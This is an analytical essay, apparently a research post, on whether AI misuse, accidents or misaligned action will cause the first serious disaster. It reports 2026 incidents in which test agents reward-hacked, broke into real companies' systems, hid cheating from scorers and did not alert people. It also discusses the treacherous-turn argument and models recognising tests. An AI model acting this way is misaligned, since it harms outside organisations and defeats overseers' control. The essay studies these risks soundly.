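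This suggests a condition, though it is an inference from the argument and not a claim made by Bostrom, Amodei or the security specialists. If a developer's newest internal model becomes good enough today to help a person cause some harm, attackers will be able to obtain an equally capable model in L months, and the developer's internal model will be able to cause the harm without human help in H months. Misuse becomes possible first if and only if H is greater than L.

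Suppose human help lets an AI system cause serious harm a year earlier than it could alone. If outside attackers can use such a system four months after it is developed, they could cause the harm eight months before a misaligned system could. If that lag is eighteen months, a misaligned system could cause the harm six months before any outside attacker could.

We can roughly estimate H from how long a system must work without help. Suppose an attack takes forty hours of skilled work, and a person who checks in every five hours can correct any mistakes. The assisted system only has to manage five hours at a stretch, while the autonomous one has to manage forty, a difference of three doublings. If the length of work that AI can manage doubles every eight months, human help makes the attack possible two years sooner, but only one year sooner if it doubles every four months. Faster progress therefore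 weakens the case for misuse coming first, unless the lag shrinks too.

Human help probably matters most in biology, where somebody has to obtain materials and work in a laboratory. It matters less in hacking, and its importance there seems to be falling. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned about criminals using ARTEX, an open-source tool built to test computer security. Enikos' *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek account of a Washington Post article, explains that the operators supply the targets and the software works out how to break in. If a person contributes only the target, a system that chose its own target could carry out the whole attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came close to showing this, although researchers had told them to look for software flaws.

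The lag is harder to estimate, partly because attackers will take the fastest of several routes. ARTEX connects to existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so its users don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up if they can get what they need from a company's own model. For them, the lag may be little more than the time between a model's first internal use and its release. If the companies reliably block an attacker's requests, the lag is that internal period plus the time open-weight models take to catch up after the release. A comparison of publicly released models leaves out the internal period, so it underestimates this lag.

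Governments and developers think attackers can catch up soon. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. It also mentions concern that hostile states may rapidly match American AI. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI* covers an open letter in which more than 100 signatories warned that hospitals and companies could soon face AI-enabled attacks.

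*Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is more doubtful that outsiders will get access to dangerous AI. 80,000 Hours counts AI-made weapons among the world's most serious problems and worries most about bioweapons. But it thinks large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China will probably control the AI that could create new weapons of mass destruction. It considers rogue states and terrorists less likely to have it, unless they get round a model's safeguards, steal it or use open weights. A company or government that owns the newest model has no lag, so insiders could misuse it at once.

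Developers can lengthen the lag on purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model was too good at finding software flaws, and said it needed time to build stronger protections. This keeps the ability away from criminals and gives defenders time to fix the flaws. It also leaves the most capable system, for some months, able to cause harm mainly through misaligned action or through misuse by an insider or a trusted customer.

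A head start also matters less if the harm is rare once it is possible. Suppose attackers have an eight-month head start, and that misuse and misaligned action, once possible, would each cause a disaster once every five years on average. The chance that misuse comes first is 56%, compared with 50% without the head start. If each would cause a disaster three times a year, the same head start raises the chance to 93%. So the head start could decide the order for frequent harms like damaging cyberattacks. For something like an engineered pandemic, the number of people who would try, and the chance that a harmful AI aim arises and survives, probably matter more than a head start of a few months.

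### Safeguards against misuse

Developers have put a great deal of effort into stopping malicious users. Anthropic trains Claude never to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Because people can trick any model into ignoring its training, since mid-2025 the company has also run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to bioweapons. Amodei says these classifiers have held up well against sophisticated attacks. For some models, they account for close to 5% of the total running cost.

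Safeguards like these could reverse the expected order, so that misalignment causes serious harm before misuse does. They delay attackers and discourage some from trying, while tests for misaligned aims may be easier to fool. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's tests as tests, so a misaligned model might behave well until its release.

Still, a safeguard applies only to the models it is attached to. Not every company runs classifiers, and Amodei worries that companies will drop them to save money, since nothing requires companies to keep them. Anyone can adapt an open-weight model privately and remove its restrictions. ARTEX's original developer took the tool off the code-sharing site GitHub in October after reports of criminal use, but people already had copies.

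Protection outside AI companies is patchy too. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of made-to-order genetic material fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Defences are better established in computer security. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that some experts think familiar security and policy measures can largely control the danger. Lee agrees that defenders could win, but he doesn't expect them to.

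This seems to be the objection's weakest point. The strongest safeguards Amodei describes are for biological weapons, the harm he fears most, but other kinds of attack could also kill fifty people. A gang might do so by shutting down several hospitals, with AI help that no bioweapon classifier would detect.

### Attackers who don't need AI

Attackers also have to want AI's help. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher and former criminal hacker who once stopped a fast-spreading North Korean virus, told the Financial Times that most attackers have little reason to spend time and money on undiscovered software flaws when they can trick an employee into giving up a password. He says hackers have so far used tools such as ChatGPT mostly for that kind of trick. He makes an exception for the most capable states, which he suspects are stockpiling advanced attacks for later.

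Hackers broke into refrigeration systems in French supermarkets and raised the temperature until the food began to thaw. The equipment was old, no longer received updates and was connected to the internet with its default passwords. *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită pentru atacuri asupra infrastructurii esențiale* summarises a report in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre discusses the case. The centre doesn't describe it as an AI attack, but expects AI mainly to speed up and spread methods like this one.

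If that's right, the first deadly cyberattack of the AI era might not count as an AI disaster. Suppose a gang gets into a hospital network with a default password and fifty patients die. If the gang would have got in just as easily without AI, the attack is a serious crime, but it doesn't count in deciding which AI risk causes serious harm first. But if AI let the gang find and enter forty such hospitals in a night, AI made a material difference even though the method was old. So attackers' preference for old methods protects people less than it first seems.

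Amodei calls a similar doubt about biological attacks the best objection to his view, though he has rarely heard it raised. Unskilled attackers would gain the most from AI, but many are disturbed people who may lack the patience for a process that takes months. A disease could also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies many of these attackers have. Amodei thinks these deterrents are too weak to rely on, because ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and the motive only has to arise once. He still thinks an attack probably wouldn't come as soon as it became widely possible, which leaves time for another kind of harm to come first.

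### What the argument leaves out

The largest gap in the misuse argument is that it leaves out accidents. Each step of the argument compares a person using AI with an AI system capable enough to do harm alone. But an accident requires no motive, and a system can cause one because it isn't capable enough for its job.

Bostrom gives an example of well-intentioned people, not attackers, causing serious harm by mistake. In 1954 American scientists testing a new bomb design calculated a yield of about six megatons, with eight as the upper limit. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. It did, and the yield was fifteen megatons. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

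Someone who expects misuse first could answer that attackers look for the places where they can do the most damage, while errors occur regardless of how much damage they will do. An attacker who fails can also try again elsewhere, whereas a company that notices an error usually tries to fix it. These are good reasons to think that a single attack is more dangerous than a single error. But AI systems make errors constantly, wherever people use them, and attacks are rare by comparison. So even if misuse comes before misaligned action, accidents could still come before both if people put unreliable systems in charge of dangerous things soon enough.

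## The case that errors and accidents come first

An accident can happen without a malicious person or an AI with harmful aims. It is enough that many people use AI, that the systems sometimes make mistakes, and that some mistakes can spread. The first two are already true, and the third depends on where people use AI. A writing assistant's mistake usually affects only its user, while a mistake in running a power grid can leave a whole region without electricity.

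### From many errors to one disaster

Suppose AI systems take a billion actions a day and one in a million does some harm. That gives a thousand harmful errors a day. Most would be things like a wrong refund or a lost file, and they would affect different people in different places, so together they would be a nuisance but not a disaster.

Now suppose that one harmful error in 200,000 kills someone, which makes about two deaths a year. If the errors are independent, fifty of those deaths have practically no chance of falling on the same day. But the same number of errors could come from a shared fault. On most days nothing goes wrong, but once in 10,000 days (about 27 years) a fault makes 1% of the day's actions harmful, causing ten million errors and about fifty deaths.

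Both cases have the same average error rate and average death toll, but only the shared fault ever causes a serious AI disaster. The risk of such a disaster therefore depends mostly on how many errors can have the same cause, and whether one error can set off others. Wider use increases that risk. With ten billion actions a day, a fault in only 0.1% of them would kill as many people.

### Perrow's normal accidents

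The sociologist Charles Perrow studied how small failures combine. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that serious accidents are "normal" in some technologies. He called them normal because the way the system works will eventually produce one, however careful people are, not because they happen often.

His main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but no water got through because workers had left valves closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and failed to close. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. Cooling water was escaping, but the operators thought the reactor had too much of it and cut back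 the emergency supply.

Perrow blamed two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can reschedule a class if the lecturer falls ill. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow expected normal accidents in systems with both properties.

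Extra safeguards help less than one might hope, because each is another part that can fail and affect the rest. The builders of the Fermi reactor near Detroit added metal plates as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Safeguards can also hide a fault or encourage people to run a system closer to its limits.

Perrow thought better management could not fully solve the problem. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need everyone to follow a fixed procedure immediately, and an organisation can't easily do both.

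An AI-run power grid could have both properties. Supply and demand have to match almost second by second, so the coupling is tight. An AI system might set electricity prices to keep them in balance, while AI agents in millions of home batteries and car chargers buy power when it is cheap. If the system forecasts a shortage on a hot evening, it raises the price a little. The home agents have learned that a small rise often comes before a large one, so they all start charging immediately. Demand jumps, a power line overloads and disconnects, and its load moves to neighbouring lines, which then overload too.

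No agent in this story acted foolishly given the information it had. The operator might have added a second AI system to block any order that looks abnormal. That safeguard could make the blackout larger by blocking the order that would save the region, because immediately cutting off one district looks very abnormal.

Researchers have applied Perrow's theory to AI for years. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, worried about technologies that spread rapidly across sectors or operate under competitive pressure, and counted AI among them. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, combined Perrow's theory with high reliability theory, which studies how organisations such as aircraft carriers do dangerous work for long periods with few accidents. Those organisations are a good reason to doubt that accidents are inevitable in practice. Even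 if Perrow is right, his theory doesn't predict how often accidents happen. A normal accident could come next year or in fifty years, so the theory can't establish whether accidents will cause serious harm before other AI risks do.

### Will people trust AI with dangerous work?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect people to be slow to put AI in charge of systems like power grids. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes this case and compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world.

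Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is a list of about fifty ways in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people, for example by predicting crime or child abuse. Most of these still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it's hard to test a complex model for every situation it will meet.

Learning from mistakes also takes longer when mistakes are harmful. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could beat any human after a few hours of playing and improving. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving, but it took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put huge numbers of unproven cars on the road.

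Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI accidents to resemble those of earlier technologies, and they expect companies and regulators to handle them with familiar tools such as liability, inspections and automatic cut-offs. They also think careless companies lose out in the market. Cruise, a self-driving company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

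If this view is right, accidents will be the typical AI harm, because people will use AI for almost everything and it will sometimes fail. But a large accident is unlikely to come early. Before an AI system ran a power grid, it would have to work well for years in less dangerous jobs, and engineers would still limit what it could do.

However, the comparison with earlier technologies is less comforting when the threshold is only fifty deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor name steamboats and mining among the industries where companies neglected safety until regulators forced them to pay for it. One boiler explosion or mine collapse could kill more than a hundred people. An AI industry that followed the same path would probably have a serious disaster at some point, perhaps before the rules were in place.

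One of their own examples also suggests that caution sometimes fails. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The model relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor suspected sepsis. Hospitals adopted the tool even though they are among the most heavily regulated places where people use AI.

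The claim that adoption will be slow is the first of six that the AI Futures Project disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such critics were confusing deployment (making a tool available) with diffusion (people changing how they work). Nearly a year after ChatGPT introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but that included software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11%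 the year before.

They also conceded that new AI abilities now reach everyone at once, so people no longer have years to get used to a technology before deciding whether to use it. They accepted that their whole thesis might be wrong, which they thought more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Narayanan still held to the main claim in a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He expected AI's large effects, good and bad, to take decades because so many obstacles lie between a new ability and its use.

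The figures in the September reply are old, and AI agents have since become much more capable. Even up-to-date averages would leave a gap in the argument, because a single careless doctor or grid operator in charge of something dangerous can cause the first disaster, just as a single terrorist can, even if most operators are careful.

Experienced companies can be careless too. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage in the company's cloud business, according to *AI News Digest* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge. Amazon blamed its employees, but even if that's fair, an employee had let an agent do something that could cause a long outage.

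Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that agents can be good on average and still unreliable. They helped write a paper that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). A careful company would see this lag as a reason to wait, but one that looks only at the average score might not discover the failures until after it has given the agent real work.

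### What the incident records show

So far, unintended harm from AI appears to be more common than intended harm. Within those two classes, Hoffmann distinguishes six mechanisms behind the cases in the AI Incident Database.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
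| AI misuse (intentional) | A user does harm with a system that its developer built for other purposes | State hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems (intentional) | An attacker makes a system misbehave | Users tricking a chatbot into explaining how to commit crimes |
| AI failures (unintentional) | A system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | Wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition |
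| Failures of human oversight (unintentional) | People fail to catch or correct a system's error | Drivers reacting too late when driver-assistance software fails |
| Integration harm (unintentional) | A system works as intended but does harm where people use it | Chicago police chasing automated gunfire alerts and reaching emergency callers later |

Hoffmann then applied the categories to a random sample of 200 incidents and found that most were unintentional. AI failures played a part in 89, more than any other mechanism. In 48 others the harm seemed intentional, but she couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one. Some incidents involved several mechanisms, so the counts don't add up to 200.

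The database relies on news reports, so it overrepresents incidents that journalists find interesting. Hoffmann suspects that this exaggerates misuse compared with dull integration harms, which would make accidents even more common than they look. But victims of a cyberattack often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, so some misuse never gets counted.

A larger analysis, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), covers 962 incidents from the same database and describes typical ones, from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams. A car crash is usually an accident and a scam is misuse, but neither comes close to fifty deaths. These records are good evidence that accidents are frequent, but poor evidence about the rare, very large accidents that would have to happen for accidents to come first.

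### Errors that appear everywhere at once

Most accidents will probably stay small. If a hospital finds that its software recommends the wrong drug, it can switch the software off, which usually stops the problem. Attackers, however, adapt, so a count of past incidents may understate how dangerous attackers will become.

But people can take a long time to notice an error. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Recipients complained, but neither the state agency nor the company that supplied the software found the error until a lawsuit forced them to look.

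In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to catch immigrants who had sent someone else to take their English test. Over three years, the software marked 97% of the recordings as suspicious. That figure should have caused alarm, but human reviewers declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Deaths would probably have brought a faster response, but only if someone had connected them to the software.

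Accidents are hardest to connect when many organisations share a model. Suppose 2,000 hospitals each put 500 drug orders a day through assistants built on the same AI model, and an update makes the model get the dose wrong in one order in a thousand. Staff catch 95% of these errors, and one in ten of the patients who receive a wrong dose dies. The update would kill five patients a day across all the hospitals, or fifty in ten days. But each hospital would expect only one such death every 400 days, so after ten days almost every hospital would have seen nothing unusual except a few wrong orders that its staff had caught.

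This is the best reply to the claim that people will withdraw faulty systems in time. A fault in software that only one hospital uses kills a few people at most before somebody finds it, but a fault in a shared model reaches every hospital that uses it on the same day. However, staff at the hospitals in the example catch about 9,500 wrong orders in those ten days. If someone collected those reports centrally, they could find the fault well before the fiftieth death.

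Safeguards that look independent can also fail together if they share a model. In the earlier example of a thousand harmful errors a day, each error might have to get past three automated checks that each miss 1% of errors. If the checks fail independently, one error gets through about every three years. If all three run on the same model and miss the same errors, ten get through every day. Even if only 1% of the errors that one check misses are missed by all three, one still gets through about every ten days.

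Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They say that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and that it would be little comfort if the company responsible later went out of business. They also warn against too many products relying on one model, and recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. But people wrote those worms, and attackers can exploit any weakness that products share, so shared models make large attacks more likely as well as large accidents.

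A shared fault doesn't always do harm everywhere at once. Each customer gives the same model different instructions and data, so a flaw may show up in one place this month and in another the next. Developers can also release an update to a few customers first and watch for problems, which would probably catch the fault in the hospital example. This kind of trial is less likely to catch a fault that appears only in rare conditions. If a grid controller fails only in extreme heat, a trial in spring won't reveal the fault, and the first heat wave may trigger it in every region that uses the controller.

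## The case that misaligned AI action comes early, or gives no early sign

Some people expect misuse to cause serious harm before misaligned action does, because a person with AI's help can cause a given harm before an AI system can cause it alone. Some critics think misaligned action will arrive early in a crude form, because an agent trying to finish a task may break rules that stand in its way, even without a long-term plan. Others think an AI system with long-term aims would behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. If so, a misuse disaster could easily come first and reveal almost nothing about the later danger.

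Before 2026, the evidence for either view came mostly from theory and laboratory tests. That year, several AI companies found that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers. These break-ins are good evidence that crude misaligned action has already begun, but much weaker evidence about systems that might be waiting for a better chance to act.

### Cheating on a task

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so if cheating raises the score, training makes cheating more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a famous case from a decade ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to hit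 the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

The boat harmed nobody, but an agent that can write code and use a network may behave the same way on other people's computers.

In an experiment described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when the program scoring it would reward that advice. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic sells, did nothing as bad in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can be enough to produce such behavior, but not how often ordinary training does so, because Anthropic chose the worst tasks on purpose.

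### The break-ins of 2026

The largest known case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using 898 exercises called ExploitGym, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 began looking for answers elsewhere, and from July 11 they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says they obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. The agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

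Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they assumed in their reasoning that the scoring would also check how they had solved the exercise. OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. A system trained to chase a score is more likely to take such a risk for nothing than a cunning planner is.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, investigated independently. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack. Some refused to take part, but none alerted a person.

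OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Three models had broken into three organisations while attempting exercises against fictional targets:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
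- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes a similar case, relaying what Google told the Wall Street Journal about tests in May. Google had set a Gemini model to get information from a fictional company, which again shared its name with a real one. In separate runs, the model got into the real company and two others. Google says the model did no harm and stopped each time after recognising that it had entered a real service. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During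 Security Tests* says instead that the model stopped once it had confirmed it had access. That would be much weaker evidence of restraint, because the model would have stopped only after the break-in had succeeded.

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In a later email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI said that the agent read some of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, knew of no wider damage to the network but was angry about how long OpenAI had taken to tell his government.

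| Incident | Break-in | When the developer found out | When the victim found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 19, eight days later | By July 16, from its own monitoring |
| Claude and three organisations | From April | July 24, up to about three months later | July 27, from Anthropic (two of the three) |
| Gemini and three companies | May | Late July, about two months later | Date not public |
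| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12, up to 54 days later | September 11, from an email OpenAI had sent the day before |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, but the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. An OpenAI executive agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents.

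The developers weren't much better at noticing. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would have caught the April break-in. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is a tiny share, although most of the 481 million probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone.

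### Misalignment, poor containment or both

In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude that the exercises were simulations without internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built them. In its written reasoning, Claude often described real systems as part of the simulation. On this account, the mistake was mainly Anthropic's and Irregular's.

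By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task. It also admitted that it shouldn't have relied only on what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

The researchers got their main evidence by re-running the models from points in the original transcripts and changing the information the models saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that this was unauthorised.

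These results are a reason to treat the break-ins differently. Shah and colleagues' test for misalignment is whether a system knowingly causes harm. By that test, the break-ins where a real company shared the fictional target's name were at least partly mistakes, since a human tester might have made the same one. Mythos 5's behavior is closer to misalignment, because it barely changed when the evidence was clearer.

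Google rejects the word "misalignment" for its case because Gemini stopped, but stopping once may have been luck. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped when it recognised a real target, yet when Anthropic re-ran it, it continued the attack most of the time.

OpenAI blames both its models and its safeguards. It had not applied the protections used in its products to these tests, and says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But in late May an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, and the warning didn't get to the people who handled the security problem in July.

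Both explanations can be right, because either a sealed test environment or a model that reliably stopped would have prevented most of the harm. Better containment protects people from agents in tests, but a company that uses an agent for real work has to give it access to real systems, where safety depends much more on how the agent behaves.

### Agents that people told to hack

A sceptic could object that none of this was autonomous. In its first statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) said that the test tells models to pursue advanced hacking and that the company had made them less likely to refuse. Anthropic and Google had also given their models something to attack. A model that was told to hack may just be interpreting its task too broadly.

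This argument has some merit, because the instructions supplied the general kind of activity, and most people never ask an AI system to break into anything. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Hugging Face's investigators also saw no intent to do damage, and one of them, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

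But no person chose Hugging Face as a target. A bank that hires a locksmith to test its vault hasn't ordered him to break into the jeweller's next door to borrow a better drill. Some of the OpenAI agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and then continued. So the agents chose the targets and methods themselves, though not the original task.

The Medicare case is the best answer to the sceptic because it shows that an agent given a research task can break into a system without anyone telling it to attack something. The agent ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so this isn't a typical case of a customer's assistant going wrong.

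In the Hugging Face attack, an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, so no outside criminal could have misused it first.

### How far this is from a disaster

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, propose a way to compare cases like these. They rank losses of control by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then distinguish three degrees:

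- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and falls short of the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

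The 2026 incidents all look like deviations. They exposed data and credentials, but no one reported a death or an injury, and Hugging Face contained the worst of them within days. The costs were modest. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on searching its records for other incidents. At that rate, spending would take more than 500 years to reach the $100 billion threshold for a serious AI disaster.

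However, this scale measures only what happened, not what could have happened. Stix and colleagues stress that the danger also depends on where people use a system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that leaves a test file on a statistics server causes little trouble. If the same agent were looking for missing data in a hospital and disabled the system that tracks patients' medicines, people could die before anyone knew why. Fifty deaths would require several such failures at once, or one in a very dangerous place, but not a power-seeking agent.

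Much larger disasters probably need abilities that current systems lack. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months, which implies that the gap could close quickly. Complex describes this as a warning about what could happen without regulation. The attack on Hugging Face makes the warning more credible, since hundreds of agents divided up work that no person had given them. But they also got in one another's way, and one company's security team stopped them on its systems. To take over the internet, a swarm would have to defeat thousands of such teams,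 many of them with AI tools of their own.

His deadline falls between March and September 2027, so the absence of runaway swarms in the autumn doesn't prove him wrong. Robert Lee, the industrial security specialist, says talk of swarms distracts people from the criminals already using AI. Both could be right, because swarms can be a less urgent threat than crime this month and still appear within a year.

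### An AI system that waits

Every agent described so far broke rules while people could still stop it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a system that would follow the rules until people could no longer stop it. He called this change of behaviour the treacherous turn.

Suppose an AI system has aims that conflict with its developers' aims. While it is weak, revealing those aims would lead the developers to retrain it or switch it off. If it can work this out, it has a reason to behave well despite those aims. People then give it more access and responsibility because of its good record. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it no longer has that reason to behave well. Until then, a dangerous system and a safe one could have exactly the same record.

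Bostrom thought ordinary experience with AI could make people overconfident about its safety. Driverless cars, for example, might crash less often as they got smarter, and people would learn that smarter AI is safer. That lesson would be correct for years but wrong about an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

A system can turn harmful without having deceived anyone. Bostrom imagines one whose aim is to make its sponsor happy. While its abilities are limited, the best way to do this is to produce good work. When it becomes much more capable, it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Its aim hasn't changed, but its years of helpfulness gave no hint of what it would do.

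Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, make a related argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims line by line. They don't understand the result well enough to know what it will pursue in new circumstances. Researchers can test safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. The methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

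If this is right, the order of the first disasters is poor evidence about the danger of misaligned AI, and misuse causing the first disaster would not show that misuse is the greater danger. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI systems will have dangerous long-term aims, and then a gang uses AI to kill sixty people. The estimate should stay near 20%, because the attack was about equally likely whether or not advanced systems will have such aims.

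### Why some attempts should fail early

The strategy works only if the system waits for the right moment. Among the many systems that will exist, some will be overconfident, some will be bad at hiding their aims, and some will have little reason to be patient. So if dangerous long-term aims are common, some systems should act too early and fail where people can see it.

Waiting can be the worse choice for a system that expects its developer to replace it soon. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of success if it acts now and a 50% chance if it waits two years. If there is only a 3% chance that it will still be running with the same aims after two years, waiting gives it a 1.5% chance overall, so it does better by acting now. But if its successors would probably share its aims, it could let them act instead. Bostrom recognized this possibility too.

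The chance of an early warning depends heavily on the number of independent systems. Suppose twenty models have dangerous aims and each has a 10% chance of acting too early. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one reveals its aims. If all twenty come from the same original model and would make the same mistake, the chance is only 10%, so even a million copies of one model may provide little more warning than a single copy.

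This changes how much a quiet decade should reassure people. Someone who starts with a 20% suspicion, and who would notice any failed attempt, should lower it to about 3% if the models are independent, but only to about 18% if they all fail or hide together. The early-failure reply is good when many companies build different systems by different methods, but much weaker when the whole industry copies a few models.

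The 2026 break-ins aren't clear examples of the failed attempts that this reply predicts. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. OpenAI's agents did try to hide their cheating from the program that scored them, but apparently to pass the test rather than to gain power later. These are failures of systems with narrow, short-term aims, as one would expect if crude misaligned action comes early.

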